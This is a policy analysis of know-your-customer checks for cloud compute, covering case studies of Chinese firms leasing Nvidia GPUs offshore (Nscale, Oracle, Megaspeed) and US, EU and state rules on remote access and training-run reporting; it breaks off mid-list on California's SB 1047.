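Adding up a developer's workloads or spending requires knowing which accounts belong to it. Banks face the same problem and use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. In 2023, when US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips, Egan and Heim proposed that the government require similar checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading model.

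### Five checks

The provider first confirms that the customer exists. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors' names, and checks them against government registries. A company formed last month to sign a single contract could pass this check with genuine papers.

In the second check, the provider looks for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Egan and Heim use a definition from US financial rules that covers anyone who, directly or indirectly, owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. A simple way to measure an indirect stake is to multiply the ownership percentages along the chain. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of the customer has an indirect stake of 30%, which is above the 25% threshold. The control test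 matters because a person can run a company without owning any of it. For each owner, the provider would record a full name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.

Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of funding as a risk factor that could lead a provider to demand an explanation or withdraw access. The provider can also check whether the company that pays the invoices is the one that signed the contract.

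The customer then states how it plans to use the computing power and, if it plans to sublet any of it, to whom. Providers can collect these statements easily but have trouble verifying them. Egan and Heim suggest starting with what the customer ordered. A provider already knows the type of cluster, how the GPUs are connected and how many chip-hours the customer has bought, and these tend to vary with the intended use.

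Finally, the provider repeats the checks as the customer's use grows. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the compute threshold. A customer that reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access. If a run took 90 days to reach the threshold at a steady pace, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72, leaving 18 days after the second to trace an owner through several countries. Egan and Heim expected most checks to happen much earlier, because a customer who wants thousands of GPUs normally has to negotiate with a sales team. The provider would also recheck the customer if a contract outgrew the stated project or the pattern of use didn't fit it.

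Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected KYC to cost little for compute providers because only a handful of customers would exceed the threshold. They also expected some customers to keep hiding behind shell companies, and suggested that a government team carry out its own investigations and spot checks.

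### Renting chips and smuggling them

Chinese companies can't lawfully import the most advanced Nvidia chips, but reports describe two ways they use them anyway. One is smuggling the chips into China in breach of export controls. The other is offshore leasing, in which the chips stay in another country and the Chinese customer uses them over a network.

Smuggling was always illegal, but lawyers and journalists widely interpreted the law as allowing offshore leasing until November 2026, when a new US rule required licences for much of it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now disputes that interpretation.

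An investigator has to show where the chips are to prove smuggling, but has to find out who uses the chips and who pays for them to understand a lease. A cloud provider's KYC checks help with leases, but the provider has no records of chips smuggled into a private data centre.

Egan and Heim favored monitoring offshore cloud customers over banning them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much computing the customer has used, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. They also warned that a blanket ban might send Chinese customers to providers outside the United States. By 2025, some had already gone to such a provider.

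### Nscale and its largest customer

Nscale, a British neocloud whose backers include Nvidia, had revenue of $33 million in 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* reports that $24 million of that, or 73%, came from one customer, a Singapore company called Spring. The Financial Times identified Spring as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring's contract covered 2,304 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway.

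*ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) traced the deal through documents Nscale filed to sell shares in New York. The prospectus, filed on 18 September 2026, warned investors that the company depended on a few customers but didn't name the largest. An exhibit to an earlier draft of the registration papers did name Spring. The exhibit was a $105 million loan agreement with Macquarie Bank as the lenders' agent. The loan paid for the 2,304 GPUs, and the agreement cited a cloud contract between Spring and an Nscale company, first signed in June 2025 and restated that September.

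According to Dina, neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance, and the claim that Spring is linked to ByteDance comes from the Financial Times. Yet Tom's Hardware writes that Macquarie imposed special conditions because of that link. Both could be right if the lender knew who owned Spring but left the owner's name out of the loan agreement.

Under those conditions, Nscale had to monitor how Spring used the chips and report any "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls. Nscale also had an outside firm carry out due diligence on both Spring and ByteDance. The lender's monitoring requirement is close to what researchers have proposed that governments impose on cloud providers.

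The clause may be hard to apply, because steady use of a fixed block of GPUs isn't an anomaly. Training a large model on 2,304 closely connected B200s would also be a normal use of them. The clause seems more likely to apply to a change in the arrangement, such as an unexpected request to connect the cluster to machines elsewhere. Tom's Hardware doesn't mention Nscale reporting any anomaly.

At 40% utilisation, the cluster's 2,304 B200s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 56 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* cites a price of $3.09 an hour per B200 on a three-year contract, from a 2025 filing by the Japanese operator Datasection. If Spring paid the same rate, the $24 million in revenue corresponds to about 7.8 million GPU-hours, enough for 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at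 40% utilisation. Neither calculation shows what Spring ran on the chips.

As far as the reports show, nobody deceived Nscale. It knew who Spring was and had commissioned research on Spring's parent company. The public did not know the customer's full identity, though part of it had been reported. In May 2025, Data Center Dynamics relayed a Bloomberg report about a document for potential investors, which described a pending partnership between Nscale and ByteDance. The filings added the subsidiary's name, the number of chips and the location.

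Nscale's dependence on Spring may also have limited how strictly it could enforce the conditions. A provider that cuts off the source of 73% of its revenue may not survive. This pressure should ease, because Nscale has since signed much larger contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic and expects Spring's share to fall below 20%. But Dina reports that a single unnamed customer still provided 52% of Nscale's revenue, about $73 million, in the first half of 2026.

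Nscale must now apply for a US licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

### Tencent's leases

On 1 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had further agreements with Chinese customers for at least 30 megawatts of capacity, worth around $3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* relays the details, which came from internal documents and people familiar with the arrangements. One of the customers, Tencent, had agreed to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at a data centre in Indonesia. Boursorama reports that the chips would use nearly half of the site's initial 24 megawatts. Nscale had also held talks with Alibaba.

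Nscale expects to complete the Indonesian site in early 2027, so this lease became public before Tencent could use the chips. A contract can give earlier warning than any measurement of a running GPU, but it shows only what the customer will be able to do.

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed a much larger lease with Oracle, the American cloud provider, for about 100,000 chips in several data centres in South-east Asia. The five-year deal was reportedly worth roughly $7 billion, with about 30% paid in advance. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Reuters later reported that Oracle had abandoned the deal under pressure from the Trump administration.

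The price works out at $1.60 per chip per hour. That was about 43% below the going rate for an H100 on a one-year contract, but nobody has said which chips Oracle would have supplied. An outsider who knew the contract's exact value still couldn't have worked out how much computing it would buy.

Such deals were common by then. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent also had an agreement worth more than $1.2 billion for chips that Datasection ran in Japan and Australia. It has also named ByteDance and Alibaba as the biggest clients of data centres in South-east Asia, and says that Chinese companies use the capacity especially for training. In these reports the provider already knows that its customer is the Chinese company, so it would have learned little new from a KYC check.

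### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is a much less clear case. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation into its origins. Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up an offshore unit in Singapore. By 2024 Megaspeed, then little known in the industry, had committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs over the following year. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

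Bloomberg later reviewed trade records and put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia equipment at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Datasection paid $272 million in 2025 for servers with 5,000 B200s, or about $54,000 per GPU. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy around 85,000 B200s. Megaspeed bought other models too, so the true number of GPUs could be quite different, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs only about 14,300 B200s.

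Megaspeed reportedly rented much of this equipment to Alibaba. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) sets out the companies' connections, partly from Malaysian company filings. Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, which owns Speedmatrix. Alibaba owns none of the three, but Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment and intellectual property as security.

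Someone who checked only Speedmatrix's beneficial owner would have followed the ownership chain to Swiftdata and missed Alibaba, whereas tracing the payments would have led directly to Alibaba. A company can control most of what happens on a cluster without owning any shares in the business that runs it.

US authorities took more than two years to act publicly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US authorities open an investigation into possible export-control violations |
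| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list |
| 17 November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice departments publish a joint statement on the investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List |
| 24 November 2026 | Malaysia says it will advise its data centres not to serve the seven companies |

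A company on the Entity List can't receive goods covered by US export controls without a licence. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will review applications from these seven companies with a "presumption of denial". The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, which was long enough for several 90-day training runs on the chips it already had. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, who asked why the department had taken so long.

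Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* points out that nobody has established the central allegation, that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Justice Department is criminally investigating the company but hasn't charged it, and Singapore is examining whether it broke local law. The Commerce Department based the listing on the risk that the seven companies would divert technology in future, which is a lower standard than proof that they already had.

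Megaspeed says it is a lawful business and complies with US export controls. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. YTL said reports that its data centres helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue".

The report about Alibaba's use of the Johor chips is separate from the allegation of diversion. If all of Megaspeed's chips are still in South-east Asia and Alibaba used them remotely, the arrangement was a lease like ByteDance's in Norway. Officials could largely settle whether any chips were diverted by counting them. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any.

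The case also exposes a gap in Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, which relies on the cloud provider to check its customers. Here the provider is itself under investigation, so an authority would have to decide whether to believe its records, even if they showed exactly who used every GPU.

The next company up the supply chain is the chip seller, which knows where it sent the hardware but doesn't normally know who logs in afterward. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia has said that it recently formed a committee to oversee compliance with export controls. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that Malaysia's trade minister also wants Nvidia to be more open about who buys its chips.

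### Lenders and landlords

GPUs are so expensive that many neoclouds borrow to buy them, and their lenders can ask for information that a government would need a new law to get. A lender can ask to see the customer's contract, since the customer's payments will repay the loan. It also has a financial reason to care about export controls, because a borrower may default if a government order forces it to drop its main customer.

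A lender's usefulness as a monitor depends on who it is. Macquarie required Nscale to monitor its Chinese customer. Apex, which lent to Megaspeed's subsidiary, belongs to the group that reportedly used the chips, so it would have had no obvious reason to report its parent company even if the lease had been unlawful. A regulator reading a loan agreement should therefore check who owns the lender as well as who owns the customer.

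Landlords know less. YTL said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity in Johor, and Malaysia's trade ministry said Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own servers and AI chips. Such a landlord can at least check the tenant's name against a list.

Malaysia's investment agency planned to send every data-centre operator a notice naming the seven companies and recommending that operators refuse them space, hosting and other services. Malaysia has 117 data centres, at least 55 of them in operation, so one notice can reach the whole industry quickly. But the list would not identify an eighth company with the same owner, so operators would also need to check who owns their tenants.

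Even the official list caused some confusion over one company's nationality. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) counted three companies listed under Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that PT Megaspeed was not a Malaysian company, and The Business Times identified it as the group's Indonesian subsidiary. A landlord who searched only Malaysia's company register would not have found it.

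Landlords may also be reluctant to turn tenants away. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese companies.

### Signs that justify a closer look

Egan and Heim listed features, adapted from banking practice, that might mark a customer as high-risk. The two cases support some of these features and add others. Each feature also has an innocent explanation.

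| Sign | Where it comes from | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company is newly formed | Megaspeed, set up in 2023 | Many AI companies are new, and large groups form a subsidiary in each country |
| It spends far more than its known business could support | Megaspeed's $2 billion commitment | Investors or a large customer may have provided the money |
| Its funding is unclear or comes from the likely user | Egan and Heim; Apex's loan to Speedmatrix | Parent companies pay bills, and customers often finance equipment |
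| Its owner is in a country subject to controls | Egan and Heim; Spring | The subsidiary may be open about its owner and acting within the law |
| Ownership changes after the first check | MSFusion, one of the seven listed companies | The owner may simply have sold it |
| It sublets the computing | Egan and Heim; Megaspeed | Reselling capacity is an ordinary business |
| It orders or uses more than its stated purpose needs | Egan and Heim | Projects grow and plans change |
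| Much of its data goes to or comes from a country of concern | Egan and Heim | It may have users or staff there |

MSFusion shows why checking ownership once isn't enough. Megaspeed described it as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands, so a provider that had checked only in 2024 would have had the wrong owner on file.

Nobody has measured how well these signs work. Egan and Heim offered theirs as a starting point for consultation, and the Megaspeed signs come from a company that was already under suspicion. As a hypothetical illustration of the difficulty, suppose that 1,000 customers rent at a large scale and 10 of them are hiding their real user. Each sign appears in 80% of those 10 customers and 20% of the honest ones, independently of the other signs.

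| Signs required before a check | Hiding customers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| Two | 6.4 | 39.6 | 14% |
| Three | 5.1 | 7.9 | 39% |

Requiring three signs makes the flags far more accurate but misses about half of the customers who are hiding something. Real signs probably aren't independent. A foreign company's new subsidiary will be young, have money from its parent and spend more than its own history can explain, all for the same innocent reason, so a provider learns little more from seeing all three signs than from seeing one. It would learn more by asking the customer for its parent's accounts and the final user's name, then checking the answers.

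### How the cases came to light

| Case | What made it public | What the provider or seller knew |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale and Spring | A loan agreement in a stock-market filing, then the Financial Times | Nscale had commissioned due diligence on Spring and ByteDance |
| Nscale and Tencent | Internal documents and people who spoke to the Financial Times | The reported agreement was with Tencent |
| Oracle and Tencent | People who spoke to the Financial Times | The reported agreement was with Tencent |
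| Megaspeed | The New York Times, Bloomberg's review of trade records, company filings and a US investigation | Nvidia sold to Megaspeed until June 2025, and Bessent has questioned how well it knew its client |

None of these reports attributes the discovery to a cloud provider's monitoring of a customer's usage, though a provider could have kept such a discovery quiet. In the leasing cases, the provider had negotiated with the customer, so it had no need to detect anything.

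The sources that did work also have gaps. Stock-market filings exist only for companies that want public investors, and Nscale's filings named the subsidiary but not its owner. Trade records track equipment crossing a border, so they could show the size of Megaspeed's purchases but wouldn't show a new tenant using chips already in place. Journalists depend on people willing to talk.

Most of the useful documents existed long before anyone published them. Nscale and its lenders signed the loan agreement in June 2025, 15 months before the Financial Times connected Spring to ByteDance. An authority entitled to see the agreement and the due diligence behind it could have learned the customer's name, its owner, and the number and location of the chips without measuring any computing.

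## What the law requires providers to check and report

The law determines whether an authority can see a provider's contracts and customer checks. US governments have tried requiring a report when a training run passes a certain size, and restricting which companies can use the chips, regardless of what they use them for. The federal government began with reporting requirements in 2023 and had moved to restricting access to chips by the end of 2026.

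### A federal reporting line at 10²⁶ FLOP

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require AI developers to report plans to train any model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would also have to report how they would protect the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

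The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including cloud providers, to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second at their theoretical peak. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 H100s. The 32,500 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days have only a third of that capacity. A developer could therefore have had to report a training run even though the cluster it ran on was too small for the provider to have to report.

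In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed collecting these reports every quarter. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal effort to make developers report training runs by size.

### The January 2024 proposal

The 2023 order also directed the Commerce Department to look at foreign customers of American clouds. Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* describes the proposal that followed in January 2024. US providers would have had to set up programmes to identify their customers, tell the department how those programmes worked, and make their foreign resellers do the same.

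A provider that knew a foreign customer was training, or was about to train, a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have named the customer and given the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the security measures for the finished model. For a 90-day run, the government could have received the report before training ended.

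The department could also have ordered providers to restrict a customer, or every customer in a country, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, which is longer than many training runs.

The proposal set no compute threshold for reporting. Its only technical figure was "at least tens of billions of parameters", and a provider normally can't see how many parameters a customer's model has. The figure is also low. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $230,000 of H100 time at the October 2026 transaction price. Fist wanted the department to use the executive order's compute thresholds instead, and thought billing data would help a lot in identifying the customers who could reach them. He also expected that anyone who could pay for a leading training run could afford fake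 identities and shell companies.

Another objection was that the reports would have included details of a customer's training practices, and the provider is often the customer's competitor. Fist gave the example of a French AI company that might not want its American cloud provider tracking which models it was developing.

The proposal appears never to have taken effect. The department hadn't issued a final version when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The training reports depended on that order, but the identity checks also had a basis in an earlier one, which Trump signed in January 2021. The revocation left the earlier order in place, so the department could in principle still adopt the identity checks.

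### Cloud services and export controls before 2026

For most of this period, BIS's published position was that renting out computing power wasn't an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

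In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. It would also have controlled the parameters of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

That month it published guidance for chip exporters instead. The warning signs included customers that wouldn't explain what the chips were for and data centres that couldn't show they had enough power and cooling to run them. The guidance also singled out data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. If each H100 and its share of the servers and cooling takes 1.4 kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 of them.

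BIS also warned that exporters could need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. The guidance created no duty to report a customer, but an exporter that ignored a warning sign would find it harder to claim that it hadn't known where the chips were going.

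### The licence trigger in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applied immediately while the bureau collected comments until 19 January 2027.

A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS says this much computing power can train or run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work.

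The exact formula for a chip's TPP is:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length of each number in bits. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, 2 × M is about 989.5, so its TPP is about 15,832. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. A provider can therefore calculate TPP without knowing which format the customer uses. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips.

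Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using TPP figures from National Law Review and peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Compute in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
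| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The rule uses whichever number format gives a chip its highest TPP. For the B300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, at which it is especially fast, so it reaches the trigger with less 16-bit computing.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the trigger "notably low". The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the trigger. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.5 million at the October transaction price. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary leased in Norway total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the trigger.

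### Parents, intermediaries and linked sites

The rule applies based on a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. According to National Law Review, the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

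It is less clear how much control matters. The trigger itself refers to the location of headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that the instructions on customer checks appear to extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the trigger as covering any company owned or controlled by people or companies in those countries. A company with a Singaporean owner that depended on a Chinese lender could be covered only under the broader reading.

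The rule covers capacity provided "to or for" a listed company, so providing it through an intermediary still requires a licence. Holland & Knight quote a BIS explanation that extends this to a customer from outside China that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides it with models. A provider therefore needs some idea of who will receive its customer's models, as well as who owns the customer.

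The trigger appears to apply to the combined capacity a data centre provides to all such companies. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together have 12.7 million TPP, enough to require a licence, although neither customer's share would require one alone.

BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a digital link is enough if the sites work as a single system, so a provider with one pool of GPUs in several countries may have to treat the pool as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that such providers consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate.

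A customer could still rent 700 H100s at each of five unconnected data centres. Each site would provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the trigger. Training one model across all five would require connecting them, which might make them count as linked, but an operator would realise this only if it knew about the other four.

### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

Under US export rules, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true. Under the November rule, if a data centre won't or can't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

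Suppose a neocloud in Norway wants to buy 5,000 GPUs. The seller has to ask how the neocloud checks its customers and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, and keep a record of the answers. A neocloud that refuses because its contracts are confidential may be unable to buy the chips. The presumption therefore gives foreign data centres a commercial reason to share information that BIS might struggle to obtain directly, although it has less influence over those that already have all the chips they need.

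If a data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to listed companies after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even if they never leave the building. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. So a single GPU lease could put a provider in breach even if every chip sale was lawful. A seller that ships chips without a licence has to warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one.

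Data centres that were already over the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Applying by then is not enough, even though BIS will decide each case individually. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift, so it is unclear what a provider would violate by missing the deadline.

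The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on online shops and social media. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content. ByteDance, for example, might want the exemption for the software that chooses TikTok videos, but would lose it if the same GPUs also trained a chatbot. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. To check that the GPUs are used only for recommendations, the provider would need either measurements of the workload or evidence from the customer.

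### The countries singled out

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever they are for. BIS considers these countries to have a higher risk of chips being diverted to users who aren't allowed to have them. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only approved companies are involved.

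In the five countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the products. The exclusion doesn't cover the limit on leasing, so an American cloud company could import chips into Malaysia without a licence under the country rule, but would still need one to provide more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

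The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

None of this applies to chips in the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip in an American data centre hasn't been exported, so the rule doesn't by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents it remotely. In this respect, the rule that took effect is narrower than the one the department proposed nearly three years earlier, in January 2024, which would have required the provider to identify that customer and report a large training run.

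### Who receives the capacity and how large the run is

The November lease rule depends on who receives the computing capacity, while reporting thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP depend on the size of a training run. An American company could train the world's largest model on rented GPUs in Norway without triggering the lease rule, unless it was training the model for a company from a listed country. A Chinese company renting 800 H100s in the same building would trigger the rule even if it left them idle, because the limit applies to the capacity it can use.

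The rule also doesn't stop a customer from slowly completing a fairly large training run. A Chinese company with 700 H100s would stay below the limit, but at 40% utilisation it could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months.

A provider can check the capacity limit more easily than a FLOP threshold, because TPP is fixed for each chip and the provider doesn't have to estimate utilisation or recognise training. Finding out who owns or controls the customer is harder.

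### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips abroad, and BIS argues that remote access to the same chips should face similar limits. Formally, the rule still regulates hardware, since it requires a licence to export or transfer a chip for a particular use.

WilmerHale doubts that this is enough. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, but the new rule appears to regulate a service, sometimes one that a foreign company provides on chips it has owned for years. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding the agency's authority to cover cloud access. That support suggests BIS did not already have this authority, though an agency may also support a bill to settle a doubt.

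The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it hadn't become law when BIS issued the rule. The bill will lapse if the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027 without enacting it, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

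Wiley thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but doesn't overturn it, because providers can still rent out most computing without a licence.

### Was the leasing already illegal?

BIS also says that a rule from October 2023 already covered some of these leases. That rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country. According to BIS, this always included exports on such a company's behalf, for example when the company used more than 50% of a data centre's computing remotely. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under its current interpretation to report themselves.

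On this reading, the older rule depends on the customer's share of the data centre. The new rule depends on an absolute amount, so the two can lead to opposite results for the same lease.

| A Chinese company rents | New rule: more than 12 million TPP? | 2023 rule as BIS reads it: more than 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s | No, 9.5 million | Yes, 60% |
| 2,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s | Yes, 31.7 million | No, 20% |

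Lawyers have been sceptical of BIS's claims about past leases. Morrison Foerster call them "contestable", and Wiley write that US export controls didn't previously stop data centres from offering remote access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise says Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad. National Law Review note that the 2023 text didn't mention remote computing, and mock the idea that a ban could have existed for three years without the industry noticing.

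BIS can point out that its 2009 and 2014 opinions came before the 2023 rule and were about providing a computing service, while the rule was about exporting chips for somebody. A chip seller that knew a data centre existed almost entirely to serve one Chinese company was also in a different position from a general cloud provider. But if BIS wanted companies to treat remote use as an export on the user's behalf, it could have said so when it wrote the rule. The critics have the better case that companies lacked fair warning, and it may take a lawsuit or an enforcement case to settle what the rule's wording means.

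Providers with old leases who report themselves admit to a violation that a court might not recognise, but if they don't report, BIS may later hold their silence against them. Either way, they need records going back to 2023 of how much of each data centre a customer used.

### The EU's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the two weeks can begin before training starts.

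The Act uses "provider" to mean the model's developer, not the cloud company. It does not require cloud companies to count a customer's FLOP, look for large runs or notify anyone about them. The developer must record the compute and training time and give that record to the Commission on request.

The Act covers developers that put a model on the EU market. A company that trained a model in secret and used it only outside the EU would not have to notify the Commission. Under the EU threshold, the Commission can therefore expect early notice of a run only from a developer that plans to sell or release the model in the EU and is willing to obey the law.

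### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety policies and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

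SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers, but a training run that passes the threshold doesn't by itself require a report. Covered developers report mostly on safety. Their summaries on internal use could still reveal a large unreleased model, if the developer completed them honestly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers and uses a threshold of 10²⁶, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state's law requires compute providers to check their customers or report training runs. Illinois's frontier-AI law also appears to place duties on developers but none on compute providers.

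California nearly did regulate compute providers. The state legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, with a section on companies that operate computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- establish the customer's identity, business purpose, and means and source of payment
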